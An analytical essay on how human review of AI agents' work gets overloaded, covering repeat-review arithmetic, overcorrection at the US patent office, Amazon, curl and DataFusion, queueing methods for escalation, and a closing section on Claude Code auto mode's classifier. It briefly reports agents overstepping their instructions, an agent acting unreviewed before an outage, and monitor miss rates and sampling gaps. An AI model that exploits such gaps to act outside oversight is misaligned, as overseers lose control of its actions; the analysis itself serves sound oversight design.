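A change that a reviewer sends back usually returns for another review, so a higher rate of requests for changes also means more reviews. If a quarter of all reviews, including repeat reviews, lead to another, each new pull request needs an average of 1.33 reviews, up from 1.15 at the earlier rate of 13%. Together with 23% more pull requests, that makes about 43% more reviews.

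An increase in the share of changes that come back for another review can overload a team that would otherwise have coped. Suppose a team can do 10 reviews an hour, and agents increase its new pull requests from 6.5 to 8 an hour. If 13% of reviewed changes come back, the team needs to do about 9.2 reviews an hour and keeps up. If 25% come back, it can handle only 7.5 new pull requests an hour, and its backlog grows by one every two hours.

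The queue would shrink, though, if new pull requests fell back to 6.5 an hour, the level before agents arrived. Even if a quarter of reviews still led to another, the team would clear one waiting item an hour. The queue would stop shrinking only if the return rate reached 35%. That rate is well above the average in the Jellyfish data, though individual teams may reach it.

The calculation counts every return as a full review. A second look is often shorter, because the reviewer already knows the change and may need to check only the corrections. But some changes go back and forth many times. One interviewee in the company study described trying to coach an author's agent through comments on a pull request, but the agent eventually failed. Another had blocked a change and received a very similar one a month later.

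Respondents to the wider survey reported fewer problems than the interviewees did. Of those respondents, 24% said revisions that failed to address a reviewer's comments had become more common, and 31% said less common. They also reported seeing the same kinds of mistake across pull requests less often than before. Newman and colleagues think the interviewees' accounts may have been worse partly because they had heavier review loads and older code. If so, repeated revisions may be a serious problem only for the busiest reviewers.

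Overload reinforces itself only if it also causes more changes to come back for another review. Poor drafts don't create this loop, because an agent writes no worse when its reviewer has a long queue. Overload could cause repeat reviews in other ways. Some interviewees said that authors send out pull requests before they are ready and then press colleagues to look at them, and one thought that slow reviews made this worse. A change that waits for a week may also conflict with changes that colleagues have merged in the meantime, and then need another revision and review.

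Chen and Stratton's data could probably show how strong these links are. Within each firm, they could compare the share of pull requests sent back in weeks with long queues and in weeks with shorter ones, holding agent use constant. If the share rose with the queue, review would have the feedback that self-sustaining overload needs. If it rose only with agent use, the drafts would be the cause.

Recovery is harder to study because these estimates cover what happens after firms adopt agents, not after they cut back. If windup occurs, we would expect reviewers to keep rejecting sound changes after the number or quality of pull requests has returned to its earlier level. A firm that suspended its coding agents for a month, perhaps after a security incident, would provide a much better test than another year of growth in agent use.

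## How organisations tightened their rules after review had failed

An organisation overcorrects after a failure of review if it tightens its rules and then stays too strict once the fault has gone. The closest example is the US patent office, which allowed a shrinking share of applications during the 2000s. That share kept falling for three years after measured errors had levelled off. Amazon and the open-source project curl have tightened their rules more recently, but there is no good evidence that either stayed too strict after its problems had passed.

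### How patent examiners respond to lack of time

Patent examiners search earlier patents and publications to decide whether an invention is new and not obvious. US law presumes that an application qualifies, so an examiner who can't give a reason to reject it must grant the patent. Finding a reason takes time, and examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, which has to cover reading it, searching, writing to the applicant and answering their arguments.

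Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, measured how much more lenient examiners become when promotion leaves them less time. They followed individual examiners through their promotions, using 1.4 million applications that reached a final decision by July 2012. Each promotion cuts an examiner's hours per application by roughly 10% to 15%. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, examiners get 45.1 hours per application at the lowest grade in the study and 23.4 at the highest.

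As their hours fell by about half, examiners searched less and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the most work. Their grant rate rose by 9 to 19 percentage points. The patents they issued after promotion were also of lower quality, at least as measured by how often owners renewed them and other patents cited them.

Experience doesn't explain the pattern well, because grant rates jumped at each promotion and then drifted down while an examiner stayed at the same grade. Supervisors mostly assign applications at random, so promoted examiners were not simply getting better ones. The last two promotions also let examiners sign off more of their own work, which could itself raise grant rates. But in the estimate that gives a 19-point rise, 13.5 points came before those two promotions. A bigger weakness is that Frakes and Wasserman didn't check whether the extra patents were valid.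 They assumed that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly.

Lack of time made these patent examiners more lenient, probably because approval was the default. The pressure seems to have continued. Nearly 50 examiners told the US Government Accountability Office that they put output ahead of quality, according to its report *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts* (2025).

### The "second pair of eyes"

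The patent office as a whole became much stricter during the same years. The problems began with business-method patents, which cover ways of doing business, often online. In 1999 Amazon sued a rival bookseller over Amazon's patent on one-click ordering, and free-software campaigners protested that the office should never have granted the patent. eWeek's *The Patent Tsunami* reports that business-method applications rose from 2,400 in 1999 to 7,800 in 2000.

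In 2000 the US patent office began having a second examiner check certain business-method applications that the first had allowed. Meurer, a legal scholar, writes that the Federal Trade Commission praised this "second pair of eyes" review and recommended expanding it. The office extended it to all fields in May 2005. According to Inventors Digest, one of the main reasons was that 5.3% of allowances in fiscal 2004 had been errors.

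The figures below come from USPTO's *Quality updates and initiatives* (2009), a presentation by the patent office.

| Fiscal year | Finished applications allowed | Errors among those allowed | Refilings as a share of all filings | Applications awaiting a first decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 70.9% | – | 11.0% | – |
| 2004 | 62.5% | 5.3% | 13.0% | 528,685 |
| 2005 | 58.7% | 4.6% | 14.4% | 611,114 |
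| 2006 | 53.6% | 3.5% | 17.8% | 701,147 |
| 2007 | 50.9% | 3.5% | 19.7% | 760,924 |
| 2008 | 43.2% | 3.7% | 24.1% | 771,529 |
| 2009 | 40.6% | 3.1% | 29.9% | 735,961 |

The share of applications allowed had already fallen by eight percentage points before the second check reached most fields, so the check can't have started the decline. It may have sped up the decline by making applications harder to allow than to reject.

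The patent office's error rate stopped improving in 2006, but the share of applications it allowed kept falling. Between 2004 and 2006, the office allowed 8.9 fewer of every 100 finished applications, of which about 1.4 would have been errors. That is about five fewer sound applications allowed for every bad patent stopped. Between 2006 and 2009, it allowed 13 fewer per 100, of which about 0.6 would have been errors, or about 20 fewer sound applications for every bad patent stopped. The calculation assumes that applications did not get worse and that the office's checks found every error. Even so, it is the best sign of overcorrection in any of these cases.

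### How much stricter the office really became

Many of those sound applications probably became patents later. An applicant can pay to continue the examination after a final rejection, and the office's figure appears to count the first round as a refusal even if a patent follows. Crouch (2026), a patent law scholar, followed published applications to their final outcome. About 71% of those filed in 2001 became patents, compared with 59% of those filed in May 2006, a fall of 12 points. The office's own figure fell by 30 points between 2000 and 2009.

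The patent office looks even less strict in estimates that link refiled applications to the originals. *Patent Applications and the Performance of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (Cotropia, Quillen and Webster, 2015) puts the grant rate at about 92% for 1996 to 2013, although other researchers have argued that such corrections overstate it. Much of the new strictness therefore delayed patents rather than preventing them.

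Appeals also give little sign that examiners had become unreasonable. If examiners had been wrongly rejecting more applications, the appeals board should have overturned more of their decisions. Instead, it upheld at least part of 62% of the decisions it reviewed in 2006 and 74% in 2008. Examiners also allowed or reopened fewer cases after an applicant had filed an appeal, down from 48% in 2006 to 40% in 2008. But these figures exclude the growing number of applicants who refiled instead of appealing.

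The allowance rate may also have fallen for reasons other than a reaction to past errors. Crouch (2016) thought the director's policy was probably the main influence on the rate. A 2013 report cited alongside that judgment found the rate highly correlated with expected delay, since more applicants give up when they wait longer. A growing backlog could therefore have lowered the rate even if no examiner became stricter.

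Examiners may also have had an incentive to make applicants refile. IPWatchdog's *Allowance Rate of 45.6% at USPTO for Fiscal 2010* (2010) points out that they earned credit towards their quotas for each round and got more time for the application. This incentive alone doesn't explain the steep decline, which started only in 2002, because refiling under these rules began in August 2000.

### More rejections, more work

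The office's strictness added to its own workload. Refilings rose from about 49,000 in 2004 to about 113,000 in 2008, accounting for roughly 70% of the growth in all filings. Over the same period, the number of actions examiners took per finished application rose from 2.27 to 2.91.

This is at least part of a self-sustaining overload, because refilings took up time that examiners could have spent on the backlog. For the loop to be complete, the backlog would also have to make examiners reject more applications, and there is little evidence that it did. The backlog was also growing before 2005, because the office received more applications each year than it could begin to examine. IPWatchdog's *Second Pair of Eyes Fails Innovation in the US* (2009) blames the second check for extraordinary delays in business methods, but it gives a critic's view rather than a measurement.

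### A new director changes course

David Kappos took over the office in 2009. That August he wrote to examiners that "patent quality does not equal rejection", according to Patently-O's *Director Kappos* (2009). In the autumn the office and the examiners' union agreed on a new system that gave examiners more time for the first search and less credit for refilings. The share of applications allowed rose from 40.6% in fiscal 2009 to 45.6% in 2010. By the end of November 2011 the backlog had fallen to 668,466, according to *An Overview of U.S. Patent Operations* (Kappos, 2011).

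The patent office became less strict while more than 700,000 applications were still waiting, whereas integrator windup would have kept it strict after the overload had ended. A new director decided that the old approach was wrong. Financial pressure may also have contributed. The Patent Public Advisory Committee's *Annual Report 2009* (2009) describes a recession in which fee income fell about $170 million short of the estimate. The office had stopped overtime and nearly all hiring, and it relied on fees from successful applicants to heavily subsidise examination.

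Review stayed strict for longer in the business-method units, where the tightening had begun. IPWatchdog's *Business Methods by the Numbers* (2012) lists ten such units that had each allowed between 4% and 42% of their finished applications, and 27% overall. These rates could reflect lasting overcorrection, or they could be justified, since the units may have received weaker applications and the law on such patents was changing.

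Over the following decade the office became more lenient than it had been before the tightening. Of the resolved applications that had been filed in early 2020, 82% became patents. By early 2026 the share of monthly decisions that resulted in patents had dipped to 75%, according to Crouch (2026) in *The Real-Time View*. One swing in 20 years, under several directors, is weak evidence that the office repeatedly overshoots its target like a badly tuned controller, although the pattern looks similar on a graph.

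### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In December 2025 an outage affected AWS Cost Explorer, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, in one of the company's 39 regions. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI tool Kiro had caused the outage. Amazon attributed it to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", as quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*.

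Amazon confirmed that it had tightened its rules. According to The Stack, it introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", which covers the systems that customers use. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem on its own. If so, nobody had reviewed the agent's action, and the new rule added a missing check rather than making overloaded reviewers stricter.

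A second case of tightened rules, at Amazon, is disputed. In March 2026 the company's retail business called engineers to a meeting about several outages. The briefing note described a "trend of incidents" and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The Decoder reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change.

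Amazon calls the report of new approval requirements false. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026) cites a Financial Times report that somebody deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes from the document before the meeting. Perhaps a manager asked one division for senior approval without the company making it a formal requirement, but that is a guess.

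If the rule existed, it could easily have created a new bottleneck. A senior engineer with five less experienced colleagues, each making four AI-assisted changes a week, would have 20 changes to approve. At half an hour each, the approvals would take ten hours a week, or half the working week if agents doubled the number of changes.

*Amazon Implements 90-Day Code Safety Reset after AI-Related Incidents*, a post on the political blog Legal Insurrection, describes a 90-day programme of stricter rules, which would have ended around June. Nobody appears to have published how many sound changes the rules delayed or whether Amazon relaxed them. There also appears to be no published follow-up on the unnamed company in Chen and Stratton's interviews that required senior approval after its own outages.

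### curl closes its bounty and then its doors

curl is a free program for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. From April 2019 it ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws. The bounty led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost just over $100,000.

*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) reports that by September 2025, seven curl maintainers were handling three or four reports a week, each of which took between a few hours and several days. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, reports that over 15% of submissions used to be real vulnerabilities, but that the share fell below 5% in 2025 as the number of AI-generated reports grew sharply. The team therefore had to read at least 19 false reports for every real one, up from fewer than six.

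Milder measures did not work. LWN reports that curl asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Bans failed too, because users could open new accounts. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports and moved from HackerOne, a platform for security reports, to GitHub. A month later the flow of reports had fallen substantially, but GitHub lacked features the team needed, so curl went back to HackerOne and reopened the reporting channel in full on 1 March, without rewards.

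From about March, the reports became much better and far more numerous. In *The pressure*, Stenberg counts more than one a day by May, twice the rate of 2025, and twelve confirmed vulnerabilities halfway through the release cycle. The flood of worthless reports that had led curl to end its bounty had largely stopped, but curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still rules out rewards.

Keeping the bounty closed was not an overcorrection, even if it could look as though the rule had outlasted its cause. Overcorrection means blocking sound work, and good reports kept arriving in record numbers without payment. Restoring the bounty would probably have brought even more reports to an overloaded team. The theory also starts from a failure of review, which this case lacks. The maintainers had been overwhelmed, but they don't seem to have been accepting bad reports or missing real ones.

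In July 2026 curl accepted no vulnerability reports, so it turned away sound ones along with the rest. It reopened on 3 August, the date it had announced in June. Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*, said the maintainers needed rest after about four months of heavy pressure. The pause was a case of over-blocking during an overload. On the day curl reopened, Stenberg, in *What the bliss taught us* (2026), called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while, but said it was too early to know whether attackers had gained anything.

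The closure did not reduce the number of people using AI to look for flaws. In one week of October, curl received about 10 reports a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. On 26 October it began asking people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where outsiders can help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that attackers will also see these flaws sooner.

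The same post contains the one change that could lead to wrongful rejections. Stenberg intends to "deny and decline more vulnerabilities harder" when they don't hurt any real user. This may be sensible, since many AI-found flaws depend on combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. Outsiders will be able to check whether rejections are wrongful, because the less serious flaws are now assessed in public. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg (2026) invites people to challenge these assessments. To see whether the change led to more wrongful rejections, a researcher could judge a sample of rejected reports from before and after October without knowing their dates.

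In 2025, the computer science section of the preprint server arXiv stopped accepting review and position papers that had not passed peer review. Naito cites a surge in submissions, largely attributed to AI-assisted writing. As with curl, the reason was volume rather than a series of bad decisions by reviewers.

### What case histories leave out

Companies seldom write about a failure if they changed nothing afterwards. Most published accounts would therefore describe stricter rules even if only one failure in ten led to them, so these cases can't show how often overcorrection follows a failure. Journalists are also more likely to report a dramatic new rule than its quiet removal, so strict rules seem to last longer than they do.

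An organisation can also be right to keep stricter rules in place if a failure shows that the risk is higher than it thought. Suppose a company believes that one AI-assisted change in 1,000 causes an outage costing $100,000. A senior engineer's review costs $100 and catches half of the bad changes, so it saves an average of $50 per change, which is less than it costs. After several outages, the company learns that the true rate is four in 1,000. The review now saves an average of $200 per change, so it is worth keeping for as long as the rate stays that high.

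A period without outages may not show that the outage rate has fallen. If the company makes 100 such changes a month, it should expect 0.6 outages a quarter with the review in place, and has about a 55% chance of having none, so dropping the rule after one quarter without outages would be premature. At 1,000 changes a month, it should expect six outages a quarter, and a quarter without any would be good evidence that the fault had gone. Large companies that generate a lot of agent-written code can therefore find out fairly quickly whether a rule is still worth keeping.

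## Limiting and ordering the work that reaches reviewers

curl and the patent office changed their rules when their reviewers were already struggling. An organisation can also decide in advance what to do when agents produce more than people can read. It can slow the agents down, which engineers call backpressure, or deliberately leave some items unreviewed, which they call load shedding. Ronacher (2026), in *The Final Bottleneck*, argues that nothing else keeps a system working once input grows faster than throughput, and compares a longer queue to a bigger bathtub, which still overflows. In February OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had more than 2,500 pull requests open.

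*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, derives a similar list from queueing theory. Once requests for approval arrive as fast as operators can answer them, the organisation must add operators, change the rule for what to escalate, block the class of action involved, or refuse requests by default.

### A day with 1,000 actions

The reviewer in the earlier example, who can do 240 two-minute checks a day but receives 1,000 proposed actions, must either spend about 29 seconds on each or leave 760 waiting after the first day. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), reviewing everything at fixed capacity "preserves the appearance of equal scrutiny while reducing the scrutiny available per case".

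Now suppose 40 of the actions are irreversible, such as emailing customers or deleting data that has no backup. The reviewer could check all 40, which takes 80 minutes, and spend the rest of the day on a random 200 of the other 960. Reid and colleagues recommend this kind of ranking. They would have automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and people review actions that are irreversible, high-impact or novel, that reach outside the organisation, or for which the system's confidence is low.

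Putting the irreversible actions first only slightly reduces review of the others. A reviewer who checks a random 240 of the 1,000 actions reads 24% of everything. Reading all 40 irreversible actions first still leaves time for 21% of the rest. If two of those 40 are faulty and a two-minute check catches 80% of faults, the reviewer catches an average of 1.6 of them a day this way, compared with 0.4 using a purely random sample.

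Whether 21% is enough for the other actions depends on how often a fault recurs.

| Instances of the same fault among the 960 actions | Chance that the sample includes at least one | Chance that the reviewer also spots one, at 80% per check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 17% |
| 3 | 50% | 42% |
| 10 | 90% | 84% |
| 20 | 99% | 97% |

If a wrong setting makes agents misread dates in ten actions, the reviewer will probably find it the same day. Somebody can then fix the setting and search the logs for the other cases. But the sample contains only about two of the ten, so the other eight or so will already have taken effect. Sampling therefore protects against repeated damage that the organisation can undo once it knows about it. It would miss a single disastrous action 79% of the time, so that kind of action belongs among the 40.

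Rare faults also take longer to find. A fault that occurs once a day takes ten working days to reach about a 90% chance of entering the sample.

A proper sample also lets the organisation keep measuring errors during an overload. If 5% of the 960 actions are faulty and the reviewer spots every fault in the sample, the estimate will usually fall between about 2% and 8%. This is rough, but a rise to 15% would show up within a day, whereas skimming could hide it. Finding faults sooner also makes it less likely that a late audit will trigger stricter review after the need for it has passed.

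The sample has to be random for this to work. If reviewers pick whatever looks interesting, or software picks the actions with the highest risk scores, the share of faults they find is a poor estimate of the share among the actions they didn't review.

### When the ranking is wrong

The split depends on software putting the right 40 actions first. Suppose it mislabels another four irreversible actions a day as reversible. The sample would include at least one of them on about 61% of days, so the organisation would probably discover the mislabelling within two or three days, though only after some damage. If nobody checked the actions labelled reversible, the mislabelling could continue for months.

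False alarms cause a different problem by adding unnecessary reviews. If the software wrongly marks 3% of the 960 reversible actions as irreversible, it adds 29 reviews, or about an hour's work. At ten times the volume, the same 3% adds nearly 290, more than the reviewer can do in a day. Software that ranks actions well enough for a small deployment can therefore overload reviewers in a larger one, even if it is just as accurate.

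Whether an action can be reversed also depends on how soon someone reviews it. A company that keeps backups for three days but audits agents' logs once a week should treat a deletion as irreversible. Ranking actions one at a time can miss harm that builds up over several steps, as with the invoice rows in an ordinary-looking file.

These weaknesses are reasons to check the ranking, but they don't make a good case for sending everything to people. Turan's model shows that escalating more can be less safe if reviewers tire. Reid and colleagues suggest keeping a share of decisions for people anyway, so that they stay engaged and don't lose their skills. The random sample could serve that purpose too.

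### Caps on open work

If irreversible actions alone exceed the 240 available reviews, ranking them isn't enough and some agents have to wait. Reid and colleagues would require the system to delay actions, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers once the load passes a set limit for each level of risk. With 300 irreversible actions a day instead of 40, only the agents proposing those actions need to slow down, and the other 700 actions can go ahead under automated rules.

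A cap on unreviewed work slows agents down when reviewers fall behind, without anyone having to forecast the load. If ten agents may each have three unreviewed changes, no more than 30 changes can be waiting, which is an hour's reading at two minutes each. An agent that reaches its limit stops until one of its changes is reviewed. Because agents resume automatically as reviewers catch up, while an approval rule written after an incident stays until somebody removes it, a cap is much less likely to cause overcorrection.

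A company can cap the total amount of work sent to reviewers because it decides how many agents to run. A public project can limit how much each contributor submits, but not how many people contribute.

### Apache DataFusion's open pull requests

Lamb (2026) reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that Apache DataFusion, an open-source database query engine, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The monthly number of accounts opening their first pull request more than tripled from June to October. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours.

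Lamb, who reviews the project's code, used to think the project owed every contributor a review, because opening a pull request took effort and showed commitment. Now a coding agent can turn a short prompt into a change that takes far more effort to read than to create.

The project limited contributors without write access to three open pull requests each, not counting drafts. It asked for meaningful human oversight of agents and was quicker to close pull requests that lacked it. Lamb also used a script to find unusually prolific accounts, and closed their pull requests much more readily if they ignored review comments or replied with unedited agent output.

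Another change moved automated tests to contributors' forks, their own copies of the project, so that the tests use the contributors' computing allowance. Tests had sometimes taken more than seven hours to start, and the move brought the wait back down to minutes.

On 1 December the number of open pull requests was still climbing, and Lamb does not expect that to change. A limit of three per person can't hold down the total while new people keep arriving, since 167 accounts are enough to fill a queue of 500. There is no comparison with a similar project that changed nothing, so the total might have climbed much faster without these measures. The total is also a crude measure of success. Lamb values the limit partly because it makes contributors choose which changes matter most and explain why, which helps reviewers decide what to read.

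Moving the tests had the clearest effect, but it saved computing time rather than reading time. To reduce the reading, Lamb now sends changes back more often and insists that authors make them clear. One change shrank from more than 1,200 lines to 191 before the project merged it. Another shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164 after Lamb asked the author to put long comments into their own words. Lamb chose these examples, and both changes took several rounds of review, so the net saving in reviewers' time is unclear.

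### Charging the sender

Naito proposes a more general version of the same idea for patent offices, courts and academic journals, where anyone can submit. The institution would put a price on using review capacity, without formally excluding anyone. Naito argues that requiring people to disclose AI use would not be enough, because an institution that can't verify disclosures at scale must still review every submission as if AI might have written it.

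Submitters could be charged a fee or required to fill in a form, run a test or wait before submitting again. Naito acknowledges ethical concerns about such measures, including errors in estimating how much review a submission needs, unequal burdens and people's right to a timely answer. For example, a fee that a large company would barely notice could stop a lone inventor from applying. Requiring effort is also a weak deterrent when an agent can do the work. A rule that asks for a written explanation deters few people if their agent writes it, and DataFusion's reviewers were already receiving agent-written replies.

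Caps also exclude some good work. With three slots, a DataFusion contributor whose changes each take two weeks to get through review can complete about six a month. If reviews take a month, the contributor can complete only three. The cap is therefore tightest when reviewers are slowest. That is the purpose of backpressure, but it limits careful and careless contributors alike.

Some projects are stricter. Pi, an open-source coding agent, automatically closes pull requests from people it does not yet trust, according to Ronacher. This treats a newcomer with an excellent fix the same as someone who submits 500 changes without reading them. A cap of three is milder because it gives a newcomer a few chances to show good judgment.

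### Letting old items expire

Ronacher points out that many old pull requests can't be merged because the rest of the code has changed, and their authors may have lost interest. Closing such items automatically keeps reviewers from spending time on work that nobody can use.

The order of review matters more when requests expire. Suppose requests become useless after three days, and reviewers can handle 240 of the 1,000 that arrive each day. About 760 a day will expire whatever order reviewers use. If they take the oldest first, the queue soon holds about 3,000 requests, and almost every request they reach is nearly three days old. If they take the newest first, they review the same number while the answers are still useful.

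Reviewing the newest requests first, however, lets anyone whose request expires resend it and go straight to the front, which rewards the repeat requests that sustain an overload. Choosing at random among unexpired requests avoids this, as long as the system recognises duplicates. Expired requests also need a visible record, so that managers can find wrongful outcomes like those that probably followed timeouts in Meta's cross-check programme.

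### Weighing uncertainty against delay

Fixed escalation rules ignore how busy reviewers are. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) presents BACID, an admission-control algorithm that takes the review queue into account when deciding whether an item may join it.

In their model, software can recognise what type of post has arrived and knows how harmful posts of that type tend to be. Only a reviewer can tell how harmful the individual post is. Harmful posts have a positive cost for each period they stay up, and harmless ones have a negative cost, because removing them loses something of value. The algorithm works as follows:

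1. The software makes a provisional decision. If posts of this type have a positive average cost, it removes the post. Otherwise the post stays up.
2. It estimates the loss from leaving that decision unreviewed, r × ℓ. Here r is the average loss per period from wrong decisions about this type of post, and ℓ is the number of periods for which people will view the post.
3. It sends the post to reviewers only if β × r × ℓ ≥ Q, where Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The constant β sets how much queueing the platform accepts.
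4. When reviewers are free, it multiplies the length of each type's queue by the speed at which reviewers handle that type. They take the oldest post from the type with the highest result, and their finding replaces the provisional decision.

Lykouris and Weng set β to 1/√(Kℓₘₐₓ), where K is the number of types and ℓₘₐₓ is the longest viewing period. With two types that people view for 200 periods each, β is 1/√400, or 0.05. Suppose half the posts of the first type are harmful and half are harmless, with costs of 1 and −1. Either provisional decision then loses an average of 0.5 per period, so β × r × ℓ is 5, and the software admits posts until six are waiting. If 95% of the second type are harmful, removing them all loses an average of 0.05 per period. For that type, β × r × ℓ is 0.5, so the software admits a post only when no other post of the same type is waiting.

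Lykouris and Weng compare the algorithm with an ideal plan that has the same reviewers but no delays, and call the extra loss per period average regret. They first show that two simple policies do badly in a case where one post arrives per period and reviewers can finish one every two periods. Leaving everything to software produces an average regret of at least rℓ/2. Sending everything to people produces at least rℓ/6, because the queue grows until reviewers reach most posts too late. Both bounds grow in proportion to ℓ, the length of time people view each post.

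BACID's regret grows at most in proportion to √(Kℓₘₐₓ) when arrivals and review capacity are steady, and the bound is somewhat looser when they fluctuate. If posts stay in view four times as long, the bound roughly doubles, while the regret of the simple policies can quadruple. Lykouris and Weng also prove that no deterministic rule that stays the same over time can beat square-root growth in every setting.

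They tested BACID in a simulation of 500,000 periods. Reviewers could handle about 75% of posts for four fifths of the time and about 17% for the rest. BACID's average regret stayed close to zero, far below that of five alternatives. One alternative adjusted to changes in arrivals and staffing but ignored the actual queue, so BACID's advantage did not come only from knowing the staffing schedule.

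BACID sends fewer posts to reviewers as the queue grows, which is the opposite of windup. The rule also limits how long the queue can get, so after a surge reviewers have little to clear before escalation returns to normal.

### Reviews that exist to teach the software

So far we have assumed that the software already has estimates of how harmful each type of post tends to be. In practice these estimates come from reviewers' decisions, so there is no data on types that reviewers never see. Lykouris and Weng give an example in which text posts that are hard to judge fill one queue. The queue for videos, 95% of which are harmful, is always shorter, so reviewers never reach them. Without any data on videos, the software leaves them all up.

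Their solution is a second queue that holds at most one post at a time. The software puts a post there when it can't yet tell whether posts of that type are harmful on average, and reviewers always take it first. In a simulation of 100,000 periods, the version without this queue reviewed no videos, while the version with it soon learned to remove them. An organisation that ranks agents' actions faces the same risk, because a new kind of action that starts with a low score may never get the review that would correct it.

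Both tests used invented data, and the model assumes that reviewers never make mistakes or tire. It also assumes that the software has an accurate figure for how long a post will matter. The method relies on provisional decisions, so it fits audits of reversible work, such as taking down a post, much better than approval of irreversible actions, such as an agent's payment.

### Changing the threshold as the queue grows

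Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, study a similar problem in which the AI's reliability can also change. An item's risk score determines how much the organisation expects to lose if nobody reviews it. In their model, the software should escalate the item only when

expected loss without review > labour cost + cost of the extra delay to everyone else

The last term, called the shadow price of capacity, is the cost of delaying other items. Suppose a review costs $4 in labour. When the queue is short, the delay from an extra item might cost $1, so the software should escalate anything with an expected loss above $5. When the queue is long, the delay might cost $16, which raises the threshold to $20.

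The threshold for review should fall again when the AI becomes less reliable, so that people check more of its work and the queue grows for a while instead of more risky work going through unchecked. But demand for review is then highest when reviewers are short of time. Wang and Rachev prove that if work arrives fast enough and the AI is unreliable enough, no threshold can maintain safety standards without the queue growing endlessly. The organisation then has to slow the agents or find more reviewers.

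Their rule assumes that the organisation always knows how reliable the AI is. An overloaded team may learn of a drop in reliability weeks late. It would then lower the threshold after the agents had recovered and send reviewers a lot of unnecessary work. The cause of this apparent overcorrection would be delayed information, not accumulated error. Reviewing a random sample of the agents' work would shorten the delay.

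### Choosing which waiting item to read first

Somebody has to decide the order in which queued items are reviewed. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) considers moderation queues in which the harm from a post awaiting review depends on how many people will see it, which nobody knows in advance.

In their example, a text post and a video arrive in every period, and reviewers can handle one item per period. An unreviewed text post costs 2 in each of five periods, or 10 in total. An unreviewed video costs 3 in its first period. Half of all videos then go viral and cost 6 in each of the next four periods, while the rest cost nothing more. The average video therefore costs 15, so ranking by expected cost puts every new video ahead of the text posts. Reviewers never reach the text posts, which cost an average of 10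 per period.

Waiting one period before deciding whether to review a video reduces the average loss per period from 10 to 8. Reviewers let each new video run, which adds a loss of 3, and review it in the next period only if it has gone viral. In the half of periods when no video has gone viral, they review a new text post instead. The other half of the text posts go unreviewed, which adds an average loss of 5 per period.

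The practical version of their method ranks a post by this score:

probability of a violation × (views in the last period + predicted remaining views, up to a cap)

The cap keeps videos with a slim chance of enormous popularity from dominating the queue. A video with a 1% chance of getting 200 million more views has 2 million expected views, which would rank it ahead of a video certain to get 1 million. With a cap of 10 million, its expected views fall to 100,000, and reviewers can return to it if it becomes popular.

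Gocmen and colleagues tested the method on the daily views of 14,041 real YouTube videos, with randomly generated probabilities of violation. Reviewers could check between 1% and 20% of the posts in the queue. The method reduced views of rule-breaking posts by at least 3.6% compared with existing rules, including one that Meta has used. It needed 11% to 20% fewer reviews to match the two better existing rules, which would save a reviewer who does 240 checks a day about 26 to 48 of them.

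The gains are modest, and nobody has shown them on a live platform. Two of the four researchers work at Meta, and an agreement between MIT and Meta funded the work. The method also assumes steady arrivals and staffing, which an overloaded team is unlikely to have. It kept its advantage when the violation scores contained random errors, but when the initial estimates were inaccurate, a version that updated them as evidence came in did much better than methods that did not.

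Waiting to learn more before reviewing an agent's work makes sense only for some tasks. A faulty internal report does little harm until people start to rely on it, so an auditor could wait to see which reports people open. Deleting a database, however, does most of its damage immediately.

### The cost of slower agents

Managers who bought agents for their speed are unlikely to welcome a rule that stops the agents. Ronacher observes that teams whose members both wrote and reviewed code never felt they should program more slowly. People tell him privately that they can't keep up with the pace they have created.

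The managers' objection is sometimes right. Suppose each action is worth $2 to the company, 5% of actions are faulty, and a fault costs $20 to repair. An unreviewed action is worth $1 on average, so limiting the agents to the 240 actions a person can check each day would cost the company about $760 a day. But if a fault costs $100 to repair, each unreviewed action loses $3 on average, and the same limit saves about $2,280 a day.

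A company's agents will usually take some actions whose faults are expensive to repair and others whose faults are not, which favours slowing only the first kind. But the lost output appears in this week's figures, while the cost of faults may not appear for months. Without a random sample of actions and a record of what past faults cost to repair, a manager has little evidence to weigh against the lost output.

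## Automated first review, safe defaults and recovery after overload

Software can check agents' actions first and pass only a few to human reviewers. Claude Code's auto mode does this, and Anthropic has been making it the default for new sessions since August 2026. Automated review greatly increases capacity, but an organisation still has to decide what happens when the software is wrong or when nobody is free to review the cases it passes on.

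### How auto mode decides

Actions that change nothing, such as reading or searching files, run immediately. So do most edits to files inside the project, because the user can inspect and undo them with version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier unless one of the user's rules already covers them.

The classifier has two stages. A fast yes-or-no filter leans towards blocking, and if it flags an action, the model reasons about that action before deciding. Anthropic found that the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of a sample of its employees' ordinary actions, while both stages together blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions missed, from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases of agents overstepping their instructions. With so few cases, the true rate for both stages could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

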